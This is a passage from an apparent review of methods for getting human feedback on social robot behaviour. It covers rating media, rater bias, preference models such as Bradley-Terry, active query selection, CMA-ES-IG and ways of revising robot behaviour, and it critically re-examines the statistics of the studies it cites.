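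The gap looks smaller in a simple count. People chose the version they rated warmest in 17 of 29 cases, the one they rated most competent in 17 of 28, and the one they rated most likeable in 14 of 26. The totals differ because the researchers left out people who had no preference or gave two versions the same top score. Always guessing C would have been right for 13 of the 31 people who had a preference.

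The researchers also ran nine such tests and did not mention correcting for this. A standard correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0056, and neither warmth (p = 0.033) nor competence (p = 0.007) would pass. The result is a good reason to include RoSAS in another study, but even its best scores often pointed to the wrong robot. A team that wants to know which version people would choose should ask them directly, and use a questionnaire to help explain the answer.

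### Video, virtual reality and live encounters

Raters can watch a video, put on a virtual reality headset or meet the robot in person. Video is cheap and shows everyone the same thing, but it leaves out the robot's physical presence and any response to the viewer. Virtual reality gives a sense of size and distance, though the rater knows the robot can't bump into them. A live encounter includes the robot's physical presence and its responses to the rater, but it costs more, differs a little each time, and is limited to people who can get to the robot.

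Video can be good enough for testing how people respond when a robot simply approaches them. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) cites earlier work that found strong general agreement between people whom a real robot approached and people who watched the approach on video. The researchers still avoided video for situations that normally need interaction. The team behind *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) filmed a four-legged robot waiting at a closed door from a passer-by's viewpoint. They then asked viewers whether the person in the video had responded as they would have, a useful check on whether viewers could put themselves in the situation.

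People may understand a robot's signals less well in person than on video. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested a wheeled robot that signalled events such as a turn or an error, using either a strip of lights or a small humanoid mounted on top, which gestured and spoke. On average, 97 people who watched videos online interpreted 65% of the signals correctly, but 139 museum visitors who saw the robot in person interpreted only 35% correctly, with the largest drop for the lights.

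Apart from the medium, the two groups differed in where they came from and how they watched. The online viewers could replay the videos, and the visitors watched in groups of up to 30 people, some of whom may have had a poor view. But a real corridor also has distractions and poor views, so a team that relied on the online result would probably overestimate how well its lights work.

*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 34 studies comparing physical robots with robots on screens or in virtual reality. On average, it found no significant difference in how humanlike the robots seemed, how much they felt like social beings, or how engaged people were. But the results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so the medium may matter in some situations. These measures also don't show whether people would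 choose the same behaviour in each medium. The average participant was under 35.

De Heuvel and colleagues had 31 participants judge the same 25 pairs of paths in virtual reality, in video from above, and in video from where the simulated person stood. For any two of these views, participants made the same choice 67% to 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

It is unclear whether the medium explains the other choices, because nobody judged a pair twice in the same medium. If people picked the path they really preferred eight times in ten, whatever the medium, two sets of their answers would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so noise alone could explain the result.

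The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of an effect. When people's choices differed, they tended to prefer shorter, straighter paths on a screen and, in virtual reality, paths that stayed further from the person. The researchers did not test this pattern for significance, but they also trained a navigation system on each set of answers. The system trained on choices from virtual reality kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for the one trained on video from above. Teams should therefore keep the medium and camera angle the same from round to round, or they may mistake the effect of a different view for a change in people's preferences.

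A distance that people like in virtual reality may be wrong for a real robot. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people let a robot come closer in reality than in virtual reality. In the paper's own experiment, 28 people guarded computer servers with the help of patrolling robots. Half of the people did this on a screen and half in real buildings. Reported workload differed significantly between the groups. Interviews and comments made during the task showed that the groups also used different strategies and trusted the robots differently.

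This suggests using video to discard weak versions, then testing the rest with a real robot, especially if distance, sound or the robot's reactions matter.

### How the robot's looks can affect the feedback

Eggers and colleagues tested whether people criticise a cute robot less. They put a tablet on a robot with an arm and displayed one of two faces, a cute one with large eyes in the middle of the screen or a plain one with smaller eyes higher up. Fourteen people saw both faces. For each face, they watched four recordings of the robot trying to pick up a soft toy and move it, two successful or nearly so and two clear failures. They pressed one key to praise the robot and another to criticise it.

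As intended, people found the cute robot's face cuter than the plain one's, with average ratings of 4.0 and 2.8 out of 5. On average, they gave the cute robot 2.65 times as much praise as criticism, and the plain robot 1.71 times as much. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), even though the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the direction they expected. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes a statistical effect of cuteness.

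Participants also gave a higher overall rating to whichever robot they saw first, and the gripper broke on the second day, then started working again for the last three participants. With only 14 people, the study is a reason to look into the effect but doesn't establish it.

A team can easily guard against leniency by keeping the robot's face the same and asking raters to choose between two behaviours, since any leniency should apply to both. If the team changes the face and the behaviour in the same round, it can't tell which of them people responded to.

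Leniency is a bigger problem when a robot learns directly from praise. Eggers and colleagues cite an experiment in which 17% of people kept praising a program that played Tetris terribly. They propose that the learning program sometimes treat praise as criticism when a person has praised too many poor actions. They tried this in a simple grid game, where the program can check which actions are good. A team asking people how a social robot should behave usually can't check this.

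### Whom the raters can stand for

Many raters are students, because they are easy to recruit. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues tested Mini, a robot designed for older people, with university students aged 20 to 30. This could show whether the learning method can work, but not what older people enjoy. The behaviour scores might not apply to older people either. People had to touch the robot's shoulder to stop an activity. An older person who found that difficult might let a dull video run to the end, and the robot would count this in the video's favour. Students are better suited to finding obvious faults, such as a greeting that nobody can make out.

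*Too good to be true* (2024) notes that recruiting people through online platforms is faster and cheaper and brings in a more varied group. However, the participants are not in a real situation, and some of the answers may come from bots. A team can use online workers to learn which of two filmed greetings looks friendlier to a broad public, but not whether the greeting would still be welcome after weeks of daily use.

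Intended users are the people the robot has to please, but they are harder to find than students, and there may be more kinds of them than the designers first assume. A hospital delivery robot has to suit the nurses who load it as well as the patients who meet it in the corridor. Volunteers may be unusually fond of robots. The museum visitors in the study by Schreiter and colleagues, for example, had a keen interest in technology. When intended users are scarce, a team can test with students first to find the obvious faults and save some of the intended users for the final test.

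Experts can notice things that users may miss. A therapist might see that a robot praises a patient too early in an exercise, or that one of its movements could frighten someone with dementia. Experts may also have to speak for patients who can't answer questions. But a therapist's view of what is good for a patient doesn't show what the patient would choose. As in *InterSocialBench*, a team can separate what is inappropriate from what people prefer. Experts can rule out the behaviours that could do harm, and users can choose among the rest.

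## Estimating preferences and choosing what to show next

Raters judge only the behaviours they have seen, so a team needs a preference model to estimate how people would judge the rest. The model can be a simple formula or a trained network. It also helps the team choose what to show next, because its predictions are more certain for some behaviours than for others.

### Scoring a behaviour

Most preference models for robots begin with features, which are numbers that each describe one aspect of a behaviour. When a robot brings someone a remote control, one feature could be its speed in metres per second. Another could be 1 if the robot greets the person and 0 if it stays silent. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

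R(ξ) = ω₁φ₁(ξ) + ω₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the features of behaviour ξ, and the weights ω₁ and ω₂ are how much the person cares about each. Suppose someone has a weight of −2.5 for speed and 1 for a greeting. An approach at 0.4 metres per second with a greeting scores −2.5 × 0.4 + 1 = 0, and the same approach at 0.8 metres per second scores −1. An approach at 0.4 metres per second without a greeting also scores −1, so for this person a greeting makes up for an extra 0.4 metres per second.

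In a weighted sum, each extra unit of a feature adds the same amount to the score. This is wrong for stopping distance, because a robot can stop too far away as well as too close. Designers can fix this by adding the square of the distance as another feature. With weights of 19 for the distance and −10 for its square, for example, the score peaks at 0.95 metres. Dennler and colleagues defend the weighted sum on the grounds that designers can make the features as complicated as they like.

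Few people could write down good features for a gesture, so Dennler and colleagues trained a neural network to compress each of 1,500 gestures by the robot Blossom into six numbers and used those as the features. But a weight on any one of these numbers is hard to interpret, so the robot can learn which gestures to make without the designers learning why people like them.

### Turning scores into choices

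People sometimes pick the behaviour they like less, especially when there is little between the two. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, allows for this by turning the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(person chooses ξ₁ over ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂)))

If two behaviours have equal scores, the person picks each half the time. The behaviour with the higher score has a 73% chance of being picked if the scores differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2, and 95% if they differ by 3.

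The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so it predicts the same choices for two dreadful behaviours with scores of −10 and −11 as for two excellent ones with scores of 11 and 10. It also cannot distinguish someone who cares little about speed from someone who cares a lot but answers carelessly, because both choose the slower robot only a little more than half the time and so end up with a small weight.

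*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) extended the model so that people can also answer "About Equal". It added a threshold for the smallest difference a person can perceive. With a threshold of 1, a person would give this answer 46% of the time when two behaviours are equally good and 38% of the time when their scores differ by 1. In simulations, offering the extra answer reduced the number of wrong choices.

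The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks a favourite from the whole set, then from what remains, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a behaviour with score R is e^R divided by the sum of e^R over all the behaviours still available. With three behaviours that score 0, −1 and −2, the person puts the best one first with probability 0.67 and then gets the other two in the right order with probability 0.73. The ranking is therefore correct 49% of the time, compared with 17% for a random order.

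This calculation assumes that adding a third behaviour doesn't change how the first two compare. That assumption fails when two options are nearly the same. Someone undecided between a slow and a fast approach should still pick the fast one about half the time when a trivial variation of the slow one is added, but the formula predicts a third.

### Updating the estimate after each answer

To estimate the weights, the robot's software starts with a probability for each possible set of weights, which researchers call its belief. After every answer, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the weights that made the answer likely and lower the rest.

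Suppose there are only two possibilities. The user either prefers slow approaches, with a weight of −2.5 for speed, or fast ones, with a weight of +2.5, and the software starts with 50% for each. The robot approaches once at 0.4 metres per second and once at 0.8. Under either hypothesis the scores differ by 1, so a user who prefers slow approaches picks the slower one 73% of the time, and a user who prefers fast approaches picks it 27% of the time. If the user picks the slower one, the new probability that they prefer slow approaches is

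0.73 × 0.5 / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73

The arithmetic is easier with odds. Each choice of the slower approach multiplies the odds by 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7. After three such choices the odds are about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. If the user then picks the faster approach, the odds fall by the same factor to 7.4 to 1, or 88%, which is where they were after two answers. One mistaken answer therefore cancels only one earlier answer. Real systems do the same calculation with thousands of possible weight settings.

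The multiplication is valid only if each answer is separate evidence. A user who always picks whichever approach came second could give three consistent answers out of habit, and the software would still report 95%. Varying the order guards against this. The software also assumes that the user's weights stay the same between rounds and that one of its hypotheses is true. If the user likes a medium speed, which neither hypothesis covers, the two probabilities will still add up to 100%.

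Pooling answers from a whole panel can also hide disagreement between raters. If half of them prefer slow approaches and half prefer fast ones, a model with a single set of weights will give speed a weight near zero. Designers could then wrongly conclude that the raters don't care about speed. They should fit the model to each rater separately, or at least check whether the raters fall into groups, before they trust an average.

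### When people don't weigh everything

Someone who watches a robot arm carry a cup of coffee may concentrate on whether the cup stays level and not notice how close it passes to a laptop. The standard model would still treat this person's choices as evidence about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, changed the choice formula so that a feature can have no effect on an answer when the person isn't attending to it. They also had the robot say which feature it was unsure about and ask people to focus on it.

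Twelve people tried this with a simulated arm, answering ten queries for each of two tasks in each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robot gave the explanation and whether it started from an ordinary estimate or from one that treated the neglected feature as unknown. Giving the explanation and treating the feature as unknown each helped the robot recover the right weights, and combining them helped more. People also found queries with an explanation easier to answer.

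However, the researchers had told participants to want a level cup that stayed low and away from the laptop and the person. They had also told the software which feature earlier teaching had neglected. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an assigned preference under favourable conditions. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations stopped helping after the first few queries, because answers about one feature give no information about how to balance it against the others. Some participants made a similar complaint, and participants' rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference for those with explanations. Telling raters to watch the robot's distance may also make distance seem more important than it would be in daily life.

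The model can also be wrong about how people weigh risk. A robot that cuts through a gap between two walkers will usually save time but occasionally force someone to stop. Models usually average the score over the possible outcomes, but people may give extra weight to rare or bad ones. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) compared the two assumptions in simulated corridors, doorways and crossings. The learned behaviour was better when the model's treatment of risk matched the user's. All the users were simulated, so it remains unclear which treatment fits people who share a corridor with a robot.

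A fixed set of weights also ignores the setting, but someone may want a robot to keep further away in a kitchen than in a hallway. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the weights with the setting. Language models turned requests in everyday language into written rules for particular settings, then turned those rules into weights for route efficiency, speed, and distance from people and from objects. When the researchers asked for as much distance from people as possible, the robot's average distance in a home kitchen rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres. Its speed also fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, which they had not asked for.

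In a separate study, 24 people rated the rules and explanations that the system had written from their own requests. Participants liked both, but the robot never acted on their weights, so the study could not show whether its movement would have matched what they meant.

### Asking the most informative question

Once the software has a belief about the user's preferences, it can work out which query would teach it most. Bıyık and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using the example of a robot that can move at any speed up to 10 metres per second and has no information about what its user prefers. Asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would in theory rule out half the possibilities, but nobody could tell the two apart. They also proved that a popular method of the time gave the highest possible score to a choice between two identical behaviours, because it accounted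 for the robot's uncertainty about the answer but not the person's.

Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known

The first term is large when the robot can't predict the person's answer, and the second is large when the person would find the choice difficult. In the example with two hypotheses, the user is at first equally likely to pick either approach, so the first term is 1 bit. Even a user with known weights would sometimes pick the approach they prefer less, so the second term is 0.84 bits and the gain is 0.16 bits. Comparing 0.2 with 1.4 metres per second instead would raise the gain to 0.72 bits, because users would rarely make that mistake. After three consistent answers, repeating the original question would gain only 0.03 bits, and the software would do better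 to ask about something else, such as the greeting.

Bıyık and colleagues tested their information-gain method with 15 people in driving and throwing simulations and 12 people who watched a real robot arm reach for things. Each person answered 30 questions, half from this method and half from a comparison method, without knowing which were which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. Participants had ranked the features by importance beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so ordinary users would probably be less consistent.

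*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) argues that an ideal query balances similarity and distinctness, so that people can choose reliably. Greater contrast makes a question easier only when it makes one option clearly better than the other. For example, someone who wants a robot to stop 0.95 metres away may equally dislike stopping distances of 0.2 and 1.7 metres, even though the two are very different.

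### Why the best questions show mediocre behaviour

Maximising information gain leads to the discouraging queries that Dennler and colleagues warn about, and a simple case with two features shows why. Each possible behaviour is a point in a circle of radius 1, and the user's weights correspond to a direction. The best behaviour lies on the edge in that direction and scores 1, the worst lies on the opposite edge and scores −1, and a behaviour at the centre scores 0.

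The robot learns most from a question whose answer it can't predict, so it chooses two behaviours that its current estimate scores equally. They should also be as far apart as possible, so that the user can easily tell which is better. The two ends of a diameter at right angles to the estimated direction satisfy both conditions.

As the robot learns from the user, the better of the two behaviours it shows them gets worse. If the estimate is 60 degrees off, the two behaviours' true scores are 0.87 and −0.87, so the user sees one very good behaviour and one very bad one. If the estimate is only 10 degrees off, the scores are 0.17 and −0.17. Once it is exactly right, both behaviours score 0, halfway between the best and the worst the robot could do.

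The robot could instead show two behaviours, one 45 degrees to each side of its estimate. Once the estimate is right, both would be fairly good, scoring 0.71. They would be 1.4 units apart instead of 2, so the user would find them somewhat harder to tell apart.

### Searching for better behaviour

Another approach is to search for good behaviours directly. Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES) is a general search method that needs only rankings. It draws a few behaviours to show the user from a cloud of candidates around a central point. After the user ranks them, it moves the centre towards the higher-ranked ones and stretches the cloud in the directions that have led to improvement. It draws the next set from the new cloud, so the options improve over time.

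The sampled gestures look alike because most of them are drawn from near the centre of the distribution. A user who can't tell two gestures apart will rank them more or less at random, which can send the search in the wrong direction.

In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) combined the two ideas in a method called CMA-ES-IG, where IG stands for information gain. The version they describe in *Improving through Interaction* draws many candidates from the cloud, sorts them into as many groups as there are places in the query, and shows the middle of each group. The options are therefore spread out within a region the user already likes. This version is much faster because it doesn't calculate information gain for each possible query. With 32 features, it produced a query in about 0.005 seconds,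 while the full calculation took more than 6 seconds, a delay that an owner waiting for the robot's next gesture would notice.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the robot's uncertainty instead. It picks several quite different guesses about the user's weights, plans the best behaviour for each guess and shows the most informative pair. It can also change the simulated setting to bring out a difference between two guesses, for example by turning grass into gravel on a delivery robot's route. As the guesses get closer to what the user wants, both options should get better, so the user would see far fewer mediocre ones. People who tried the system reported less mental workload than with earlier methods.

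### Testing the methods on simulated users

Dennler and colleagues had 100 simulated users rank sets of four behaviours 30 times with each method. They measured accuracy as the match in direction between the estimated weights and the true ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They measured the quality of the options as their average true score. The table gives both, averaged over the 30 rankings, so a method that learns early scores higher than one that catches up at the end.

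| Number of features | Accuracy: information gain | Accuracy: CMA-ES | Accuracy: CMA-ES-IG | Quality: information gain | Quality: CMA-ES | Quality: CMA-ES-IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The most accurate method was information gain with 4 features and CMA-ES-IG with 32. The options that information gain produced had an average quality of zero regardless of the number of features, which is consistent with the geometry. CMA-ES-IG showed the best options throughout.

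Accuracy also fell for every method as the number of features rose. If a team describes a gesture with 32 numbers when six would be enough, its users work harder and the estimate is worse. The number of features probably matters more than the choice between these methods.

The simulated users followed the same choice formula that the software used to interpret their answers. The experiment can therefore compare ways of choosing queries, but it can't show how well any of them works for people who don't fit the formula's assumptions.

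The researchers then simulated four tasks with four features each: landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face, and designing its voice. CMA-ES-IG again showed the best options, and the researchers concluded that its accuracy was within 0.03 of the other methods in every task. However, the paper gives two sets of figures for the voice task. CMA-ES-IG is at 0.93 and information gain at 0.94 in one set, but they are at 0.80 and 0.85 in the other, a gap of more than 0.03.

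### Teaching an arm and a small robot

Fourteen people then used all three methods with real robots. They taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught Blossom to express happiness, sadness and anger. Each person spent about five minutes with a method before rating it, and ranked three behaviours at a time. They could save a favourite, and ask at any point to see the behaviour the robot predicted they would like best.

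| Measure | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much the robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Overall rank (0 = worst, 2 = best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

People ranked CMA-ES-IG significantly higher overall than either of the other methods, and they thought the robot adapted significantly more with it. They also found it significantly easier to use than CMA-ES. It scored higher than information gain on ease of use too, but not significantly, which makes sense because both methods show options that are easy to tell apart.

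The gaps on the two rating scales are all less than one point out of eight, and the clearest result is the overall ranking. But people were ranking the methods on the teaching. Nobody compared the final gestures or handovers from the three methods, so the study can't show which method produced the behaviour people liked best. The handovers had four features and the gestures six, and information gain had been slightly more accurate in simulations with about that many features, so these 14 people may have preferred a method that learned their preferences slightly less accurately.

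That trade-off could still be worthwhile for a robot that needs its owner to keep teaching it. A team that pays raters to attend one session could use information gain instead if it has only a few features.

The participants were university students aged 19 to 32. Many people who need a robot to hand them things have limited mobility, and dragging boxes into order on a screen may be much harder for them. The researchers combined the two robots' results to make up for the small sample, so it's unclear from the figures whether the advantage holds for gestures alone. The 2024 paper and the later one report on the same 14 people, and no second group has confirmed the result yet.

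### Learning how to move among people

A robot in a crowd has to deal with many people at once, and its designers may struggle to name every feature that matters. Researchers often train a neural network to score each moment of a trip, then add up the scores and apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals, as Christiano and colleagues did for simulated agents.

Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, were early to try this with people's choices. A robot that starts by moving at random gives raters little to choose between, so the researchers first steered a simulated robot through 500 trips with a keyboard and had it explore widely by itself. Ten students and professionals in robotics then made 1,500 choices between clips of about 15 seconds. The software picked pairs for which its predictions of the raters' choices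 were uncertain.

In simulations with 15 pedestrians, the trained robot spent 4.8% of its time within 0.3 metres of a person, compared with 25.1% for the best earlier learning method. A version without the keyboard trips and exploration spent 6.1%, so most of the improvement did not depend on them.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the earlier methods. Their hand-written scoring rule penalised the robot only for coming within 0.2 metres of a person, but the test counted anything under 0.3 metres as uncomfortable, so the rule did not discourage distances between 0.2 and 0.3 metres.

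The researchers also had 10 people walk around a real robot running three of the methods. Participants who spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot rated the new method more comfortable than the other two. Those who kept their distance rated all three about equally comfortable. One participant liked that the robot turned aside early to leave enough space, which a minimum-distance rule would not have rewarded. This is better evidence than the simulated distances, but it comes from two small groups with an average age of 22.

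*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a similar model without asking anybody. It compares 2,000 pairs of clips using written rules. If the robot hits someone in only one of the clips, the other clip wins. Otherwise, the clip in which the robot gets closer to its goal wins, with a strength of about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is certainty. Time spent dangerously near pedestrians changes that strength by less than 0.1, so a clip in which the robot squeezes past several people without hitting them still wins if the robot gets slightly closer to its goal.

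Chen and colleagues compared their rules with a model trained on human choices, using three learning algorithms and 500 simulated test cases. The robot reached its goal in 94.6%, 95.4% and 90.6% of cases with the rules, and in 93.2%, 82.6% and 62.2% with the model. The smallest gap is seven cases, which could easily be luck. The largest arose mainly because the robot trained on human choices ran out of time in 30.8% of cases. That robot had slightly fewer collisions, at 7.0% compared with 7.4%.

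Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the subjectivity of human raters. That complaint is fair if the aim is to reach a goal quickly without hitting anyone, which is what they measured. But a team building a social robot is trying to learn people's subjective judgements, and the rules replace these with the designers' priorities. Chen and colleagues also ran their system on a real robot, which reached its target without hitting any of five pedestrians, but they did not ask the pedestrians what they thought of it.

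## Revising the behaviour between rounds

Once a team has estimated what people want, it still has to change the robot. In the remote control example, the designers changed one number, from 0.8 to 0.95 metres. A gesture is harder to revise because a rater who calls it stiff hasn't said which joint should move differently.

### Ways to make the next version

| Method | What changes | Time for one revision | Where to look for the change |
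| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designers rewrite by hand | Anything they can program | Minutes to weeks | The settings or script of each version |
| An expert corrects the robot live | Which action it takes in which situation | Seconds | Logs of the robot's choices |
| Software tunes a controller | A few numbers, such as speed and distance | Seconds, once the answers are in | The numbers |
| Developers retrain a model on comparisons | The model's internal weights, which can affect every behaviour | Minutes to days | Only the behaviour itself |
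| A language model rewrites motion code from comments | The code for one behaviour | About 20 seconds | The old and new code |

In most of these methods, finding people and collecting their answers takes much longer than making the revision. Researchers can also use a model's critique to guide revisions, which avoids the wait, but those revisions are then not based on people's answers.

When a revision changes several things at once, researchers can't tell from a record of the changes which ones affected the ratings, and some may have an effect only in combination. With nine settings that each have two options, testing every combination would take 2⁹ = 512 versions. If the effects add up, ten versions are enough: the old one and nine that each change a single setting.

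The old version should also appear again in the new round, in case the new raters are simply more generous.

### Designers revising each other's work

In *An Iterative Interaction-Design Method for Multi-Modal Robot Communication*, Saad, Broekens and Neerincx (2020) studied how 13 industrial design students revised a robot's behaviour by hand. The students programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, to check in visitors at a clinic. Each student designed a task-oriented style, focused on the check-in, and a person-oriented style, meant to build rapport. They dragged blocks such as a greeting or an instruction into order and adjusted the robot's distance, gaze, gestures, voice, wording and eye colour. They could try each change on the robot immediately.

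Each student made a pair of designs, then revised another pair passed on by the previous student. The researchers made the pair that started this chain. A whole session took 76 minutes on average.

The researchers first placed the robot 0.5 metres from the visitor in the person-oriented style and 1 metre away in the task-oriented one. By the end of the chain, both distances were 0.75 metres. The person-oriented robot still used informal language, open gestures and small talk, while the task-oriented one was formal, kept its gestures closed and went straight to business.

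The settings moved fairly smoothly towards their final values, which the researchers interpreted as convergence. But they measured each version's distance from the last one in the chain. A series of small revisions will usually approach its end point even if the revisions are arbitrary, so the measure isn't evidence that the students were getting closer to what visitors want.

Outside raters judged the designs only after the chain was finished, so this was not an evaluation cycle. Saad, Broekens and Neerincx (2024), in *A Little Chit-Chat Goes a Long Way*, showed videos of all the designs to 301 online workers, each of whom watched the four designs from one student. The designs from the chain scored slightly but significantly higher than those the students had made from scratch. Average likeability was 4.13 out of 5, compared with 4.04, and satisfaction with the service was 5.69 out of 7,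 compared with 5.55.

This doesn't show that repeated revision improved the robot. The researchers based the first pair of designs in the chain on earlier studies, and nobody rated that pair. Overall, ratings also did not differ significantly between earlier and later students. The advantage may have come from a good starting point, or from the practice each student got before revising the inherited pair.

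The researchers also measured how clearly people could tell the two styles apart:

distinctness = (Pₚ − Pₜ) + (Tₜ − Tₚ)

Here P is how person-oriented a design seemed and T is how task-oriented it seemed. The small letters p and t show whether the student intended the person-oriented or the task-oriented style. Distinctness averaged 1.03 in the chain and 0.60 in the students' own designs, but it did not rise steadily along the chain. It was particularly low for the eighth student's revision, in which neither style had any small talk.

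A regression, which estimates how a result varies with several settings, suggested the same cause. When only one of the two styles included small talk, distinctness was about 1 point higher. This difference in small talk alone accounted for 56% of the variation in distinctness across the 26 pairs of designs, and no other setting in the analysis was a significant predictor. Distance was not in the analysis because viewers couldn't see it in the videos.

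The regression was possible because the researchers had a record of every setting. However, it can't separate the effect of small talk from the effect of extra time, because small talk made the videos longer. A better test would add an equally long exchange about the appointment to the version without small talk. If raters had judged each version before the next student started, the students could have learned early that small talk mattered more than voice pitch.

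### Correcting a robot live

A fitness instructor may know when a runner needs encouragement without being able to write a rule for it. *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2020) describes how an instructor taught the robot Pepper to coach people on a treadmill through Couch to 5km, a nine-week British running programme. The programme determined when to run and walk, and the instructor used a tablet to choose most of the robot's other actions, such as praising the runner, telling a joke or advising them to slow down.

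The robot soon began to suggest actions, which the instructor could accept or refuse. The software stored each action with a description of the moment, including the runner's heart rate, speed and personality scores. It gave an action a reward of 1 if the instructor had started or accepted it, −1 if he had refused it, and 0 if he had let it go ahead without responding.

The software chose its next suggestion by finding the most similar stored moment for each action and multiplying the similarity by the reward. For example, the current moment might have a similarity of 0.9 to one in which the instructor praised the runner, and 0.95 to one in which he refused a joke. Praise would then score 0.9 and the joke −0.95, so the robot would suggest praise. The software chose the tone, such as sympathetic or challenging, in the same way. Each of the instructor's answers could therefore affect the very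 next suggestion.

Nine people finished the study. The instructor taught the robot during 13 to 17 sessions with each person, and the robot then ran 28 sessions by itself, two to four with each. It used its actions in about the same proportions as it had under the instructor. Its behaviour also differed significantly between two runners who the instructor thought needed different kinds of support.

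The researchers compared this with a robot that followed rules they had written with the same instructor. The rule-based robot treated those two runners almost identically. The instructor had left jokes and advice to speed up out of the rules, because he couldn't specify when they would be appropriate and a mistake could upset or even endanger a runner.

Similar proportions don't prove that the robot acted at the right moments, and it never properly learned timing. The software stored the instructor's actions but not his decisions to stay quiet, so it did not learn that doing nothing could be best. It made suggestions constantly, so the researchers had to limit it to one every 30 seconds when it ran alone.

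An earlier robot tutor learned timing better. *LEADOR*, a 2021 guide to designing robots with experts, describes how a psychologist taught the tutor while it helped 25 children with a game about what animals eat. It learned, for example, to congratulate a child about two seconds after an animal in the game had eaten something. A long run has fewer clear events than a game for the software to link to an action.

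In both projects, the experts were still rejecting many suggestions when the teaching ended, but they approved of the robots' behaviour once the robots ran alone. The fitness instructor said that Pepper's suggestions could differ from what he would have said without being wrong. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean a robot isn't ready. But the approval came from the people who had trained the robots, so it is weak evidence that other people would approve.

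The runners had a more independent view, and several preferred the taught robot. One said the robot had learned to tell them to slow down when they were really tired. But the runners had spent at least nine sessions in a row with it before they met the rule-based robot again, so familiarity may have contributed to this preference.

A team that corrects behaviour live needs to save copies along the way if it wants separate versions to compare. Behaviour is easier to revise when people can inspect the reasons for a robot's choices. *Transferring Expert Cognitive Models to Social Robots via Agentic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a robot that assists the leaders of online group sessions. Its model first assesses a set of named concepts, then uses those assessments to decide whether the leader should intervene. If the decision is wrong, a person can look for the mistaken assessment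 and correct it.

### Tuning a controller's settings

Many robots have a controller with adjustable numbers, such as top speed or how strongly to avoid people. Designers can write a formula that scores the robot's behaviour and let software find the numbers that score best. But *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out that designers may then spend their time tuning the formula instead of the controller.

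In preferential Bayesian optimisation, people's choices replace the formula. The software estimates how much people would like each combination of settings and how uncertain each estimate is. It uses both to choose the next combinations to show, then updates its estimates when someone picks the one they prefer. In a simulation that the review cites, one such method satisfied user preferences faster than random search.

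This kind of revision is easy to trace because each version is a short list of numbers, but it can only improve the parts of the behaviour that those numbers control.

The differences also have to be large enough for people to notice. In *RESONATE* (2026), people rated different navigation controllers in the same scenarios. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the only significant difference was that one controller seemed less natural than two others when the robot made a narrow turn.

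### Turning comments into new motion

A language model can revise a robot's code in response to a user's comment, a job that would otherwise need a programmer. *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes GenEM, a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4. Given a situation, such as a person walking past and waving, the model describes how a human would respond. It then plans how the robot could do something similar with its head, wheels, lights and voice, and writes the code. When a user comments on the result, the model chooses whether to change the plan or only the code.

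The researchers tested four kinds of correction on three behaviours, with five attempts at each combination. The system succeeded in all 15 attempts to swap the order of two actions, 14 of 15 attempts to repeat an action and 13 of 15 attempts to insert a new one. It succeeded in only 11 of 15 attempts when it had to stop using one of the robot's abilities, because it more often called functions that didn't exist.

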